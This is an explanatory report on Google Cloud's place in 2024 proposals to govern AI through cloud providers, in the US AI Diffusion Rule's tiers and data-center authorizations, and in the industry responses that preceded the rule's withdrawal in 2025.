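# Google Cloud in compute governance proposals and the US AI Diffusion Rule

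## The 2024 proposals to govern AI through cloud providers

Google Cloud rents out computers in Google's data centers to other organizations. It is one of the three largest cloud providers, with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, and since 2024 researchers and officials have treated all three as a possible point of control over artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI models need a great deal of computing power, or "compute", and a few companies own most of it. Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to steer or regulate AI. In 2024 two groups of researchers examined how cloud providers could identify their largest AI customers and keep records on them, and one group argued that providers should have legal duties of this kind. In January 2025 the US government went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made the providers'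 overseas data centers dependent on special authorizations. The government stopped the rule that May and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

### Chips, clouds and export licenses

AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's, such as the H100, are the best known, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Developers use AI chips to train models on large amounts of data and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A leading model in 2024 needed tens of thousands of these chips working together in a data center, which supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which AWS had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

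Few AI developers can afford such a building, so most rent computing power from a cloud provider. The provider keeps the machines, and the customer uses them over a network and pays according to how many chips it rents and for how long. The industry calls the largest providers hyperscalers.

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled good to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods that need a license, decides applications and penalizes companies that ship without one. In October 2022 BIS barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organizations, and it updated the controls a year later. The controls covered shipments of physical chips, so they did not apply when a Chinese company rented the same chips in a data center abroad. By 2023 several researchers had suggested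 identity checks on cloud customers to address this loophole.

### Google Cloud as supplier and developer

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud took a record 16% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 13% a year earlier, based on figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group. AWS had 26% and Microsoft 19%. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in that year to $30.7 billion, in a market of $168 billion. The three companies' combined share was 61%, compared with 62% in 2025, so most of Google's gain came from share lost by the other two.

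Those shares cover all cloud business, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Google's lead is clearer in AI chips alone. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that Google owns around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, more than any other owner. About three quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs, whereas the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100 equivalents" by its peak speed, which ignores differences in memory and software. The estimate also covers Google as a whole, including the chips behind its own products, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a Google Cloud customer can rent.

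Google supplies computing power to outside AI companies and also trains and runs its own Gemini models on its own machines. One of its customers is Anthropic, which also has a partnership with AWS and whose Claude models compete with Gemini. A rule requiring Google Cloud to monitor its AI customers would therefore have Google monitor a competitor, and would leave open who monitors Google's own AI work.

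### The case for compute

Sastry and 18 co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, published their paper in February 2024. They compare compute with the other inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and the people who combine them. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and nobody can count talent precisely. Compute, they argue, has four properties that make it easier to govern.

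Compute is detectable because large clusters fill buildings the size of several football fields and need power on an industrial scale. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and while one customer uses a chip's capacity nobody else can. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and in 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs such as the H100.

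Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help a government see who is developing advanced AI (visibility), influence who gets the means to do so (allocation), and respond when someone breaks the rules (enforcement). They also explain that regulating finished models would not be enough, because a single copy of a trained model runs on comparatively little hardware, and a thief can steal a model and use it out of regulators' sight. Training is the stage at which a developer can hardly avoid using a large, visible facility.

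The paper discusses cloud providers as part of its argument about visibility. A regulator who knows where the chips are still knows little about how they are used, because the owners rent most of them out. But according to the paper, a few cloud providers, "primarily Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, and Google Cloud", control most of the data centers outside China that can train large models. The paper therefore discusses requiring these companies to verify who their customers are, under know-your-customer (KYC) rules borrowed from banking, and to report large uses of compute to a regulator.

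The claim about concentration still holds, at least for ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But Meta uses most of its chips itself, and newcomers are also renting out compute. Synergy's top ten for 2026 includes SpaceX and Anthropic for the first time.

The paper is a survey of options, not a joint demand for KYC rules. It covers a dozen mechanisms, some as speculative as chips that stop working when a digital license expires, and its authors differ widely on "which of these, if any, would be desirable". It also describes cases where controlling compute is a poor way to control AI. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. Researchers also removed the safety training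 from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200, a job too small for any cloud provider to notice.

### Four roles for a provider

A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the February paper, set out what the providers themselves would do. Heim and colleagues do take a position, arguing that providers should have their own legal obligations as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Companies in other industries already play a similar role. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and banks verify their customers and flag suspicious transfers. Companies that can host the training of a leading model should be easier to supervise than banks because there are far fewer of them.

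A provider acting as a *securer* protects its customers' models from theft. Heim and colleagues judge present defenses adequate against opportunistic attackers but not against state-backed hackers. A *record keeper* retains information on how much compute each customer used, which helps investigators trace responsibility after an accident. A *verifier* checks customers' identities and compares what they say they are doing with data from the machines. An *enforcer* refuses, slows or cuts off service to customers who break the rules. Providers already suspend accounts routinely, but switching off a particular model is harder because the provider would have to look inside the customer's software to find it.

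Access to cloud computing is easier to control than exported chips. The exporting government has little control over a chip once it has left the country, while a cloud provider can distinguish between customers and end a rental at any time. Sastry and colleagues argue that regulation should determine who gets access, because a company that earns money from every customer has a reason to accept too many.

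### What the bill reveals

Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider knows both numbers, since it charges for them. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large job achieves perhaps a third of that; Heim and colleagues assume 34%. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the customer's total is

60,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

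Heim and colleagues say a developer would need roughly this rental to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, required developers to notify the government of a training run. By this report's calculation, which uses the peak speed that Sastry and colleagues quote, about 38,000 chips would be enough. A provider that flagged only rentals of at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some training runs above the threshold.

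The result is an upper limit, because the customer may have trained ten smaller models, served a finished one to the public, or left some of the chips idle. The provider can look at how the cluster behaves to tell these cases apart. Training on this scale keeps the chips almost constantly busy and sends regular bursts of data between them, with little outside traffic, while inference needs a steady internet connection to users. Software trained on such patterns from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs could recognize different kinds of AI workload with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in a commercial data center, where hardware and software vary more. They also point out that a 5% error rate may be far too high when each false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

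| What the provider can look at | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Identity | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Amount of compute; possible type of work | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Type of work; amount of compute | Yes | Yes, at a cost in performance |
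| Activity inside each machine | Type of work; amount of compute | Some do | Yes, at a cost in performance |
| The customer's code and data | Training data, model design, safety tests run | No | Not applicable without access |

The last row shows the scheme's limits. A provider cannot tell from bills and hardware readings whether a model learned from genetic sequences or novels, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Yet Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences and required developers to share the results of safety tests. A provider could confirm that a large training run took place but would have to take the developer's word for the rest. Heim and colleagues hope to address this with "confidential computing", hardware that lets a customer prove one fact about a job without exposing anything else, but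 nobody had yet validated it for this purpose in commercial use.

A customer could also split a training run among several providers to keep each part below a compute threshold. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were set just above current models, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. This argument is persuasive only while the threshold stays close to the frontier and training works badly across distant sites. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that progress in training across distant sites would weaken it.

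### Objections to the cloud as intermediary

Both papers address privacy concerns by applying the duties only to very large users. At 2024 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million, more than any individual or university laboratory could afford, and European data-protection law mainly protects people, with fewer limits on data about companies. This is a good answer for now, but the compute used for notable models had been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold would cover more of the industry each year. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year because they may prove too strict or too loose. Raising this one would keep the burden on the largest developers, but a threshold that high misses small, specialized models that may also be dangerous.

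Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. AI companies now hide how much compute their models take, since competitors could use the figure to estimate what a copy would cost. A regulator that gathered such figures from every provider would have data on the whole field, which Sastry and colleagues call a "uniquely attractive target" for spies. They also concede that reporting could defeat its own purpose if a leak helped others to catch up. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most of the data themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then hold less sensitive data, but providers would make the first judgment about possible violations.

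The proposals could also concentrate power. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules could strengthen the dominant firms on which the scheme depends. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the duties would apply only to providers with very large clusters, and they want standards bodies to help smaller providers get the necessary tools. Sastry and colleagues also worry that a state authority that decides who gets compute would hold power over an increasingly important resource, and that companies may try to capture that authority.

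Customers who dislike the checks may rent from a data center in another country, which requires only a network connection. A government that acts alone therefore risks losing both the business and oversight of it. Foreign customers also have reasons to distrust an American provider with reporting duties. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transatlantic data transfers for failing to protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues propose international standards modeled on those against money laundering. They consider a "club" as an incentive, whose members would get advanced chips on condition that they supervise their own providers. They warn that such a club could hurt the American chip industry and would last only as long as the United States and its partners stay ahead in chips.

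The most awkward case for Google is a provider that is its own customer. Heim and colleagues name Google as an example of a company that builds AI data centers for its own products, and they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" wherever provider and developer are one firm or close partners. Their first remedy is to count internal use like any other, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by declining to call itself a customer. They also list whistleblower protection, direct inspections, licenses for providers, antitrust limits on partnerships, and a registry of chip sales against which officials could check what a provider declares. The registry would work less well for Google than for its rivals. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, the seller has its own records, but Google designs the TPUs that make up most of its stock, so a registry would have to record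 them at the factory. Under such measures the provider is no longer a useful intermediary but a regulated company like the AI developers it was supposed to help supervise, and the government needs its own inspectors.

### The proposed customer checks of January 2024

The US government had meanwhile begun to write part of this into law. Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above the threshold. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this. Each provider, and each foreign company that resold its services, would have had to run a Customer Identification Program to verify its foreign customers and their ultimate owners and report their large training runs. The government could also have ordered a provider to restrict an account, or a whole jurisdiction, where foreign customers had shown a pattern of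 malicious hacking.

The draft was broader than what Heim and colleagues had proposed in some ways and narrower in others. It required identity checks on all foreign customers, however little they rented, but none on Americans, although an American developer could just as well train a dangerous model. It also gave no one explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later do harm. The requirement to check every foreign customer drew the most criticism. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of company executives that advises the US president, had objected to the idea in 2023, arguing that such checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. But not everyone in the industry opposed KYC itself. Microsoft had argued in 2023 for checks on customers who use compute on the scale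 of the leading models.

The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instruction to report foreign training runs. The January 2021 order that provided the legal basis for the identity checks remained in effect. The controls on remote access that followed in November 2026 relied instead on export licenses for the chips.

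## The AI Diffusion Rule's authorizations for data centers

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS (2025) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (90 FR 4544), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which an agency issues before taking public comment, and exporters had until May 15 to comply. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed checks on customers who rent American computers. The Diffusion Rule focused instead on the chips, and a cloud provider would have to accept security, reporting and screening duties to install large numbers of them in most foreign countries.

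### Three tiers of countries

BIS already controlled advanced chips bound for China, other arms-embargoed countries and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The new rule required a license to send them anywhere in the world, with exceptions, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The exceptions depended on the destination and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese company counted as Chinese.

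Commentators sorted countries into tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could receive any number of chips there once they had signed a certificate about how the chips would be used. Tier 3 was Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries, such as China and Russia, for which BIS would normally refuse a license. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore, were in Tier 2.

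BIS measured quantities in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the TPP of an H100 as 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high merely because it works on numbers half as long. The worldwide requirement applied to data-center chips above 4,800 TPP and to some weaker ones with unusually dense circuits.

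### Routes into Tier 2

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer without a Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary license | Any buyer without a Tier 3 parent | 790 million per country for 2025–2027, or up to double with a government agreement | 50,000, or up to 100,000 |
| National authorization (NVEU) | Approved companies from Tier 1 or 2, one country at a time | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
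| Universal authorization (UVEU) | Approved companies from Tier 1 | 7% of the company's own AI compute in any one country, 25% in all of Tier 2 | Depends on the company |

Orders below a size limit needed no license, only a notice to BIS. The limit applied to a corporate group as a whole, so a company could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, predicted that the great majority of orders would fall below the limit, especially those from universities and hospitals.

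A buyer that needed more could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would normally grant it until the country reached its cap, and refuse after that. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The caps were small by industry standards. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, costing around $1 billion, could use up a whole country's allowance for three years.

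In export control, a "validated end user" (VEU) is a company that the government approves in advance, so that suppliers don't need a license for each shipment. The term predates the Diffusion Rule, which had a national version for data centers (NVEU) and a universal one (UVEU). Chips shipped under either did not count against the country caps. An NVEU holder needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build, and its allowance grew each quarter until early 2027. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS set these allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

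### The universal authorization

The UVEU was the authorization for companies like Google. A company qualified if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Tier 1, and one approval covered data centers everywhere outside Tier 3. *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025), an Oracle executive's attack on the rule, names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies that would have to apply. The owner of the chips applied, and a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided the application. BIS aimed to answer complete applications within 30 days.

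In exchange, the company had to limit how much of its AI compute it kept abroad. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, a UVEU holder could install at most 25% of its AI compute outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. An American holder could also install at most 50% outside the United States. Commentators usually state these limits as minimums of 75% in Tier 1 and, for American holders, 50% in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export rules for such a requirement about where a company keeps its computing power.

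An American provider with chips equivalent to 1,000,000 H100s, for example, would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, and at most 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country. If it reached the limit in three Tier 2 countries, it would have 40,000 left for all the others. If it placed the full 250,000 outside Tier 1, it could place at most another 250,000 in the 18 allied countries, because the remaining 500,000 would have to stay in the United States.

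These numbers depended on how many chips the company owned. A provider already at 7% in Malaysia would have to own about 14,300 more chips in total to add 1,000 there. For a single country, a UVEU often allowed fewer chips than an NVEU. The provider in the example could place 70,000 H100s in Malaysia as a UVEU, while an NVEU holder could have had 100,000 there by the end of 2025. The 7% share exceeds the final NVEU limit of 320,000 only for a company that owns more than about 4.6 million H100s. A UVEU holder could expand into more countries faster, however, because it did not have to apply again for each one. According to BIS's guide for companies, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), firms from Tier 1 could also apply for an NVEU, "with certain limitations".

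### Duties of an approved provider

Many of the duties resembled the securer and record-keeper roles that Heim and colleagues had proposed for cloud providers in 2024, but were far more detailed. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strict security standard for cloud services that hold US government data, and an accredited outside auditor had to confirm this every year. The rule banned windows in server areas and required either roving guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Providers had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country. They also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 companies. The main requirements for buildings, cybersecurity and staff took effect only in January 2026.

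The provider had to give BIS a count of the advanced chips at each facility twice a year, including those it had lost, scrapped or sold. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect both the records and its buildings. A UVEU holder had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data center in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another.

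The rule was vaguer about customers. Providers had to carry out "end user due diligence" and make sure that nobody used the chips for Tier 3 military or intelligence bodies, unlawful surveillance or censorship, but the rule did not prescribe how to check a customer's identity. NVEU holders had to give BIS a list of their customers and UVEU holders did not, so the government would have learned least about the largest providers' customers.

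### Google's own chips and foreign customers

Google's shipments of TPUs to its own foreign data centers counted as controlled exports under the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS classified chips by performance, regardless of who designed them, and no exception exempted a shipment merely because it stayed within one company. The 60-day notice for moving chips between countries was even headed "Intra-company Transfer Notification". The rule also covered foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, software or equipment. Google could send TPUs above the threshold to its data centers in Germany under the Tier 1 exception, but it needed a license or an authorization for a large shipment to India, just as it would for Nvidia chips.

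TPUs also counted toward the total from which BIS calculated the 7%, 25% and 50% limits. That total included every advanced chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, whatever they used it for. TPUs that ran Google's own products in the United States therefore raised the number of chips that Google Cloud could install abroad for its customers. Oracle's Glueck complained about this, since the work that chips do at home does not affect the danger of chips abroad.

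The rule's new control on AI models limited what a provider could do for foreign customers. It required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers in a trained model) of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally refuse licenses for recipients from outside Tier 1. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model.

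Renting out chips over a network did not in itself require a license. A UVEU holder could serve foreign customers with finished models, rent them chips for inference and let them train smaller models. But it could not train a controlled model for a customer from outside Tier 1 unless BIS agreed. This condition applied to the whole company, so it would also have covered Google Cloud's data centers in the United States. Buyers who received chips under the Tier 1 exception had to make a similar promise. BIS also warned cloud providers in general that if they helped a customer from outside Tier 1 train a controlled model, they should ask whether the customer meant to export it, because otherwise they might be aiding a violation.

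Gibson Dunn read these conditions as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips abroad. The rule's text is much narrower, because a Chinese company could still rent American chips for anything except developing a model above the threshold. Lennart Heim, the lead author of the 2024 paper on cloud providers, said on the podcast ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the rule did not address remote access. Patel and colleagues thought the gap was deliberate and that Washington preferred Chinese companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to depend on American clouds that it could later cut off.

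Patel and colleagues also argued that the rule made confidential computing "effectively illegal", because providers would have to monitor how customers used clusters of more than 10,000 chips. This is an overstatement, because providers could tell from the bill alone that most customers had used far less than 10²⁶ operations. But for the few very large customers, the provider would need either to inspect the workload or to have the hardware proofs that Heim and colleagues had hoped for.

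### The government's reasons

The White House wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States, stop smuggling and raise security standards. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text, warns that advanced models might support cyberattacks, make mass surveillance easier and help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons.

The existing system relied heavily on sellers to guard against smuggling. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy analyst who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, described reports that the operators of one data center packed up their Nvidia chips and moved them out after Nvidia had inspected the site to confirm the chips were there. BIS had too few inspectors to search worldwide for missing chips, but under the new rule it would at least have had the provider's count for each building and a right to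 check it. Heim saw this continuing relationship with the operator as the main advance over controls that end once a chip has been sold.

The location limits were a response to wealthy governments, especially in the Gulf. Goodrich compared AI data centers with chip factories, noting that the American share of world chip production fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% while Asian governments paid companies to build factories in their countries. Heim assumed that officials had chosen the 50% and 75% floors knowing that the big American providers were already above them. Data from Patel and colleagues support this. The floors would have preserved the existing distribution of compute, and few providers would have had to move anything, though the 7% limit was harder to meet.

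### Winners and losers among the providers

Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Their figures show a clear advantage for the three, though they also put Microsoft close to the limit because of its plans in Malaysia. Oracle was far over the limit. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas's analysis for the Washington research institute CSIS, Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put more than 7% of its compute there. The limit was strictest for a company with a modest fleet and one big foreign project, which described Oracle better than Google. Oracle could perhaps have applied for an NVEU in Malaysia instead, but that would have required a separate review and possibly assurances from the Malaysian government.

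Foreign companies had a slower route. CSIS points out that owners of new data centers usually borrow heavily and expect to rent them out at once. An owner in Malaysia or India waiting for an NVEU would have had loan payments but no income, and the obvious solution was to lease the building to an American provider with a UVEU. Large American providers also had the lawyers and the FedRAMP experience that a new local cloud company would lack. Harithas expected Tier 2 customers to become dependent on American clouds and saw this as part of how the rule was meant to succeed.

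The fixed caps would also have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that a country's allowance of 50,000 H100s equaled about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. The NVEU limits would have shrunk at the same rate after their last increase. A UVEU holder's limits were percentages, so they would have grown whenever it bought better chips. This difference would have favored the largest providers more the longer the rule stayed in force.

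Still, "capture" is probably the wrong word, since it implies that the companies shaped the rule for their own benefit. None of the three supported the rule. When the host of ChinaTalk remarked on this with some surprise, Goodrich replied that hardly any industry welcomes new supervision of most of its business. Some smaller clouds also had good prospects. Patel and colleagues expected CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialize in renting out AI chips, to keep growing in Tier 1 and to get licenses for Tier 2.

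The rule would also have constrained Google. CSIS, citing SemiAnalysis data, reports that the company was considering data centers with three gigawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia, a Tier 2 country. That is enough to run around two million H100s, based on the power use that Sastry and colleagues calculated. To stay within the 7% limit, Google would have had to own almost 30 million in total. The rule made Google's ordinary expansion abroad simpler than its competitors', but it would have ruled out a project on this scale for years.

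### No known UVEU approvals

There is no known public record of Google or any other provider obtaining UVEU status. BIS opened the authorizations as soon as it published the rule, so early approval was possible, and it planned to list approved companies in the regulations. But no provider needed approval before May 15. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the head of BIS told his staff on May 13 not to enforce the rule.

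## The cloud companies' campaign and the withdrawal of May 2025

Technology companies began criticizing the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it and continued after President Trump took office. Oracle rejected the rule's whole approach, while Microsoft wanted to keep parts of it. Google complained about the burden on cloud providers but did not propose a replacement. Anthropic, a Google Cloud customer, asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it.

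### Oracle's attack on the draft

Oracle knew the main terms of the draft by early January 2025. Ken Glueck, the Oracle executive whose earlier attack named the companies that would need a universal authorization, published *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* on January 5 (Glueck, 2025). He accused BIS of regulating "nearly all commercial cloud computing globally" in a single step, without consulting the industry.

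Glueck argued that most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. Banks use them to detect fraud, and software companies use them to add AI features to sales and accounting programs. Cloud providers therefore keep AI chips in hundreds of foreign data centers, mostly in numbers far too small to train a leading model, and a license requirement based on the chip covers all of these sites. Glueck also objected to FedRAMP High, the security standard for US government data, because thousands of commercial data centers hold no such data and do not meet the standard. He asked how the rule would treat a bank that hosts cloud equipment in its own building, and whether replacing old chips with new ones would use up a country's cap.

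Some of his complaints applied only to the draft. He expected the rule to take effect 60 days after publication, for example, but the published version gave companies 120 days and invited comments. He also called fears of smuggling unfounded, arguing that cloud providers watch the chips that earn them money. That may be true of Oracle's own data centers, but BIS also had to worry about smaller foreign operators.

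Glueck did accept that the government should control the training of the most advanced models abroad. He suggested that officials find out where the very large clusters are, who controls them and who their customers are, and regulate only those clusters. This is close to a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues. Oracle had a particular reason to prefer this approach, because its plans in Malaysia would have put it far over the rule's limit for a single country.

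### Google's response of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a 12-page document dated March 13, includes two paragraphs on export controls. Google supported the AI Diffusion Rule's security goals but argued that the rule might harm American competitiveness by "imposing disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It asked the government to give BIS enough resources and modern tools, including AI systems to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers. It also wanted faster licensing and more work with other countries on compliance.

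Google did not say which burdens it meant. Its response does not discuss the universal authorization, the limits on foreign data centers or the duty to screen customers, and it does not ask the government to repeal the rule. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, a comparison for Fortune, Meyer (2025) concluded that Google did not like the rule "at all". That is a fair guess about Google's attitude, but it goes further than what Google wrote.

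Without those details, it is hard to judge whether the burdens were disproportionate. An approved provider would have had security, staffing and reporting duties that Chinese cloud companies using Chinese chips would not. But Google was better placed to comply than Oracle or a new data-center company in India.

Google said it planned to submit a more detailed analysis of the rule by the May 15 comment deadline. No public copy is known, and it is unclear whether Google filed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket record counted 67 comments by May 17 but did not name the senders. Two days before the deadline, the government announced it was dropping the rule, so Google may have seen no point in finishing the analysis. The two paragraphs from March are the most detailed public statement of Google's position. Google's own blog post about the response was even vaguer and did not mention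 the rule.

### Lobbying disclosures

American companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter what they spent, which issues they raised and which parts of government they contacted. Issue One's *Big Tech Lobbies for a Seat at the Table* (2025) puts spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $3.8 million in the first quarter of 2025, 4% more than a year earlier. That sum covers all the company's lobbying, and the subjects in Google's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on April 21, range from online advertising to immigration and taxes. The report does not mention the Diffusion Rule; the closest entry to it is "export administration and licensing". The only contacts listed are with the House and the Senate.

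Quiver Quantitative (2025), a website that tracks lobbying data, published Google's second-quarter lobbying issues with a spending figure of $3.17 million. Those issues also omit the rule, but they include the Chip Security Act, an export-control bill then before Congress. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in January, adds the Remote Access Security Act and the GAIN AI Act. Google was evidently willing to name specific export-control measures, at least when they were bills.

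Other companies were more explicit about the rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025) quotes a filing in which Nvidia identified the rule by number. Oracle's *Lobbying Report* (2025) and Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025), both signed in July 2025, name the rule and list the Commerce Department and White House offices among the bodies contacted. Because the forms group contacts by broad subject, they do not show which office a company discussed the rule with.

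The missing entry does not prove that Google stayed out of the dispute over the rule. "Export administration" is broad enough to include the rule, and outside lobbying firms file their own reports. The disclosure law also exempts answers to public requests for comment, such as the March response. Still, the filings do not support the idea that Google ran a large campaign against this rule in particular.

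### What Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia wanted

EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025) contrasts Google's complaint with Microsoft's statement in January that it was "confident" it could "comply fully". By March, according to Meyer, Microsoft wanted the government to move more countries from Tier 2 to Tier 1. It also asked for more money to enforce the requirement that advanced chips go to data centers the government had approved as secure. Microsoft argued that Chinese companies could otherwise rent chips from small providers in Asia and the Middle East that asked few questions about their customers.

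Both requests would have suited Microsoft's business. Moving Malaysia to Tier 1 would have freed its projects there from the single-country limit. Keeping the strict security requirements, the part of the rule Microsoft could manage most easily, would have been harder on its small competitors. The security argument could still be right, since small, careless providers are a plausible route for Chinese customers.

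OpenAI also wanted a larger Tier 1, open to countries that promised to use AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. It supported some controls, and suggested a worldwide ban on chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei.

Amazon's position is known mainly through the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that represents companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. eWeek reports that the council opposed the rule and warned that it could hand America's lead to foreign competitors. Microsoft said it could comply with the rule despite the council's opposition, so the council's view is only a rough guide to what Amazon would have accepted.

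Another group, TechNet, asked for the rule to be revised. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sent to the new commerce secretary on March 20, TechNet argued that the caps would push countries such as India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy elsewhere. It preferred clear security standards and agreements between governments. It also raised the practical problem that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors. But it wanted to keep the easier terms for allied countries, the flexibility for small orders and the country-by-country controls. Only TechNet's president signed the letter, so it cannot be treated as a statement by Google or any other company.

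Nvidia was among the rule's most open opponents. It sells chips to cloud providers around the world, and caps on most countries would have limited its sales. Other chip companies made a similar case through the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which accepted in its April 15 comment that export controls are an important security tool. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the association argued that a complicated American system would make foreign alternatives more attractive, and doubted that BIS had the staff and money to enforce it.

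### The case for keeping the rule

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 29, 2025) was the most detailed public case any AI company made for the rule. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI systems within 18 to 36 months and argued that the United States had to control where the chips for them went.

Its first argument was about smuggling. Chinese companies set up shell companies in third countries, buy chips there and send them on to China. If only shipments to China and a few other places need a license, BIS may never review the sale to the shell company. A worldwide requirement would give it a chance to do so. Anthropic wanted BIS to go further and lower the threshold below which orders needed no license. That threshold was about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, and orders below it did not count against a country's cap.

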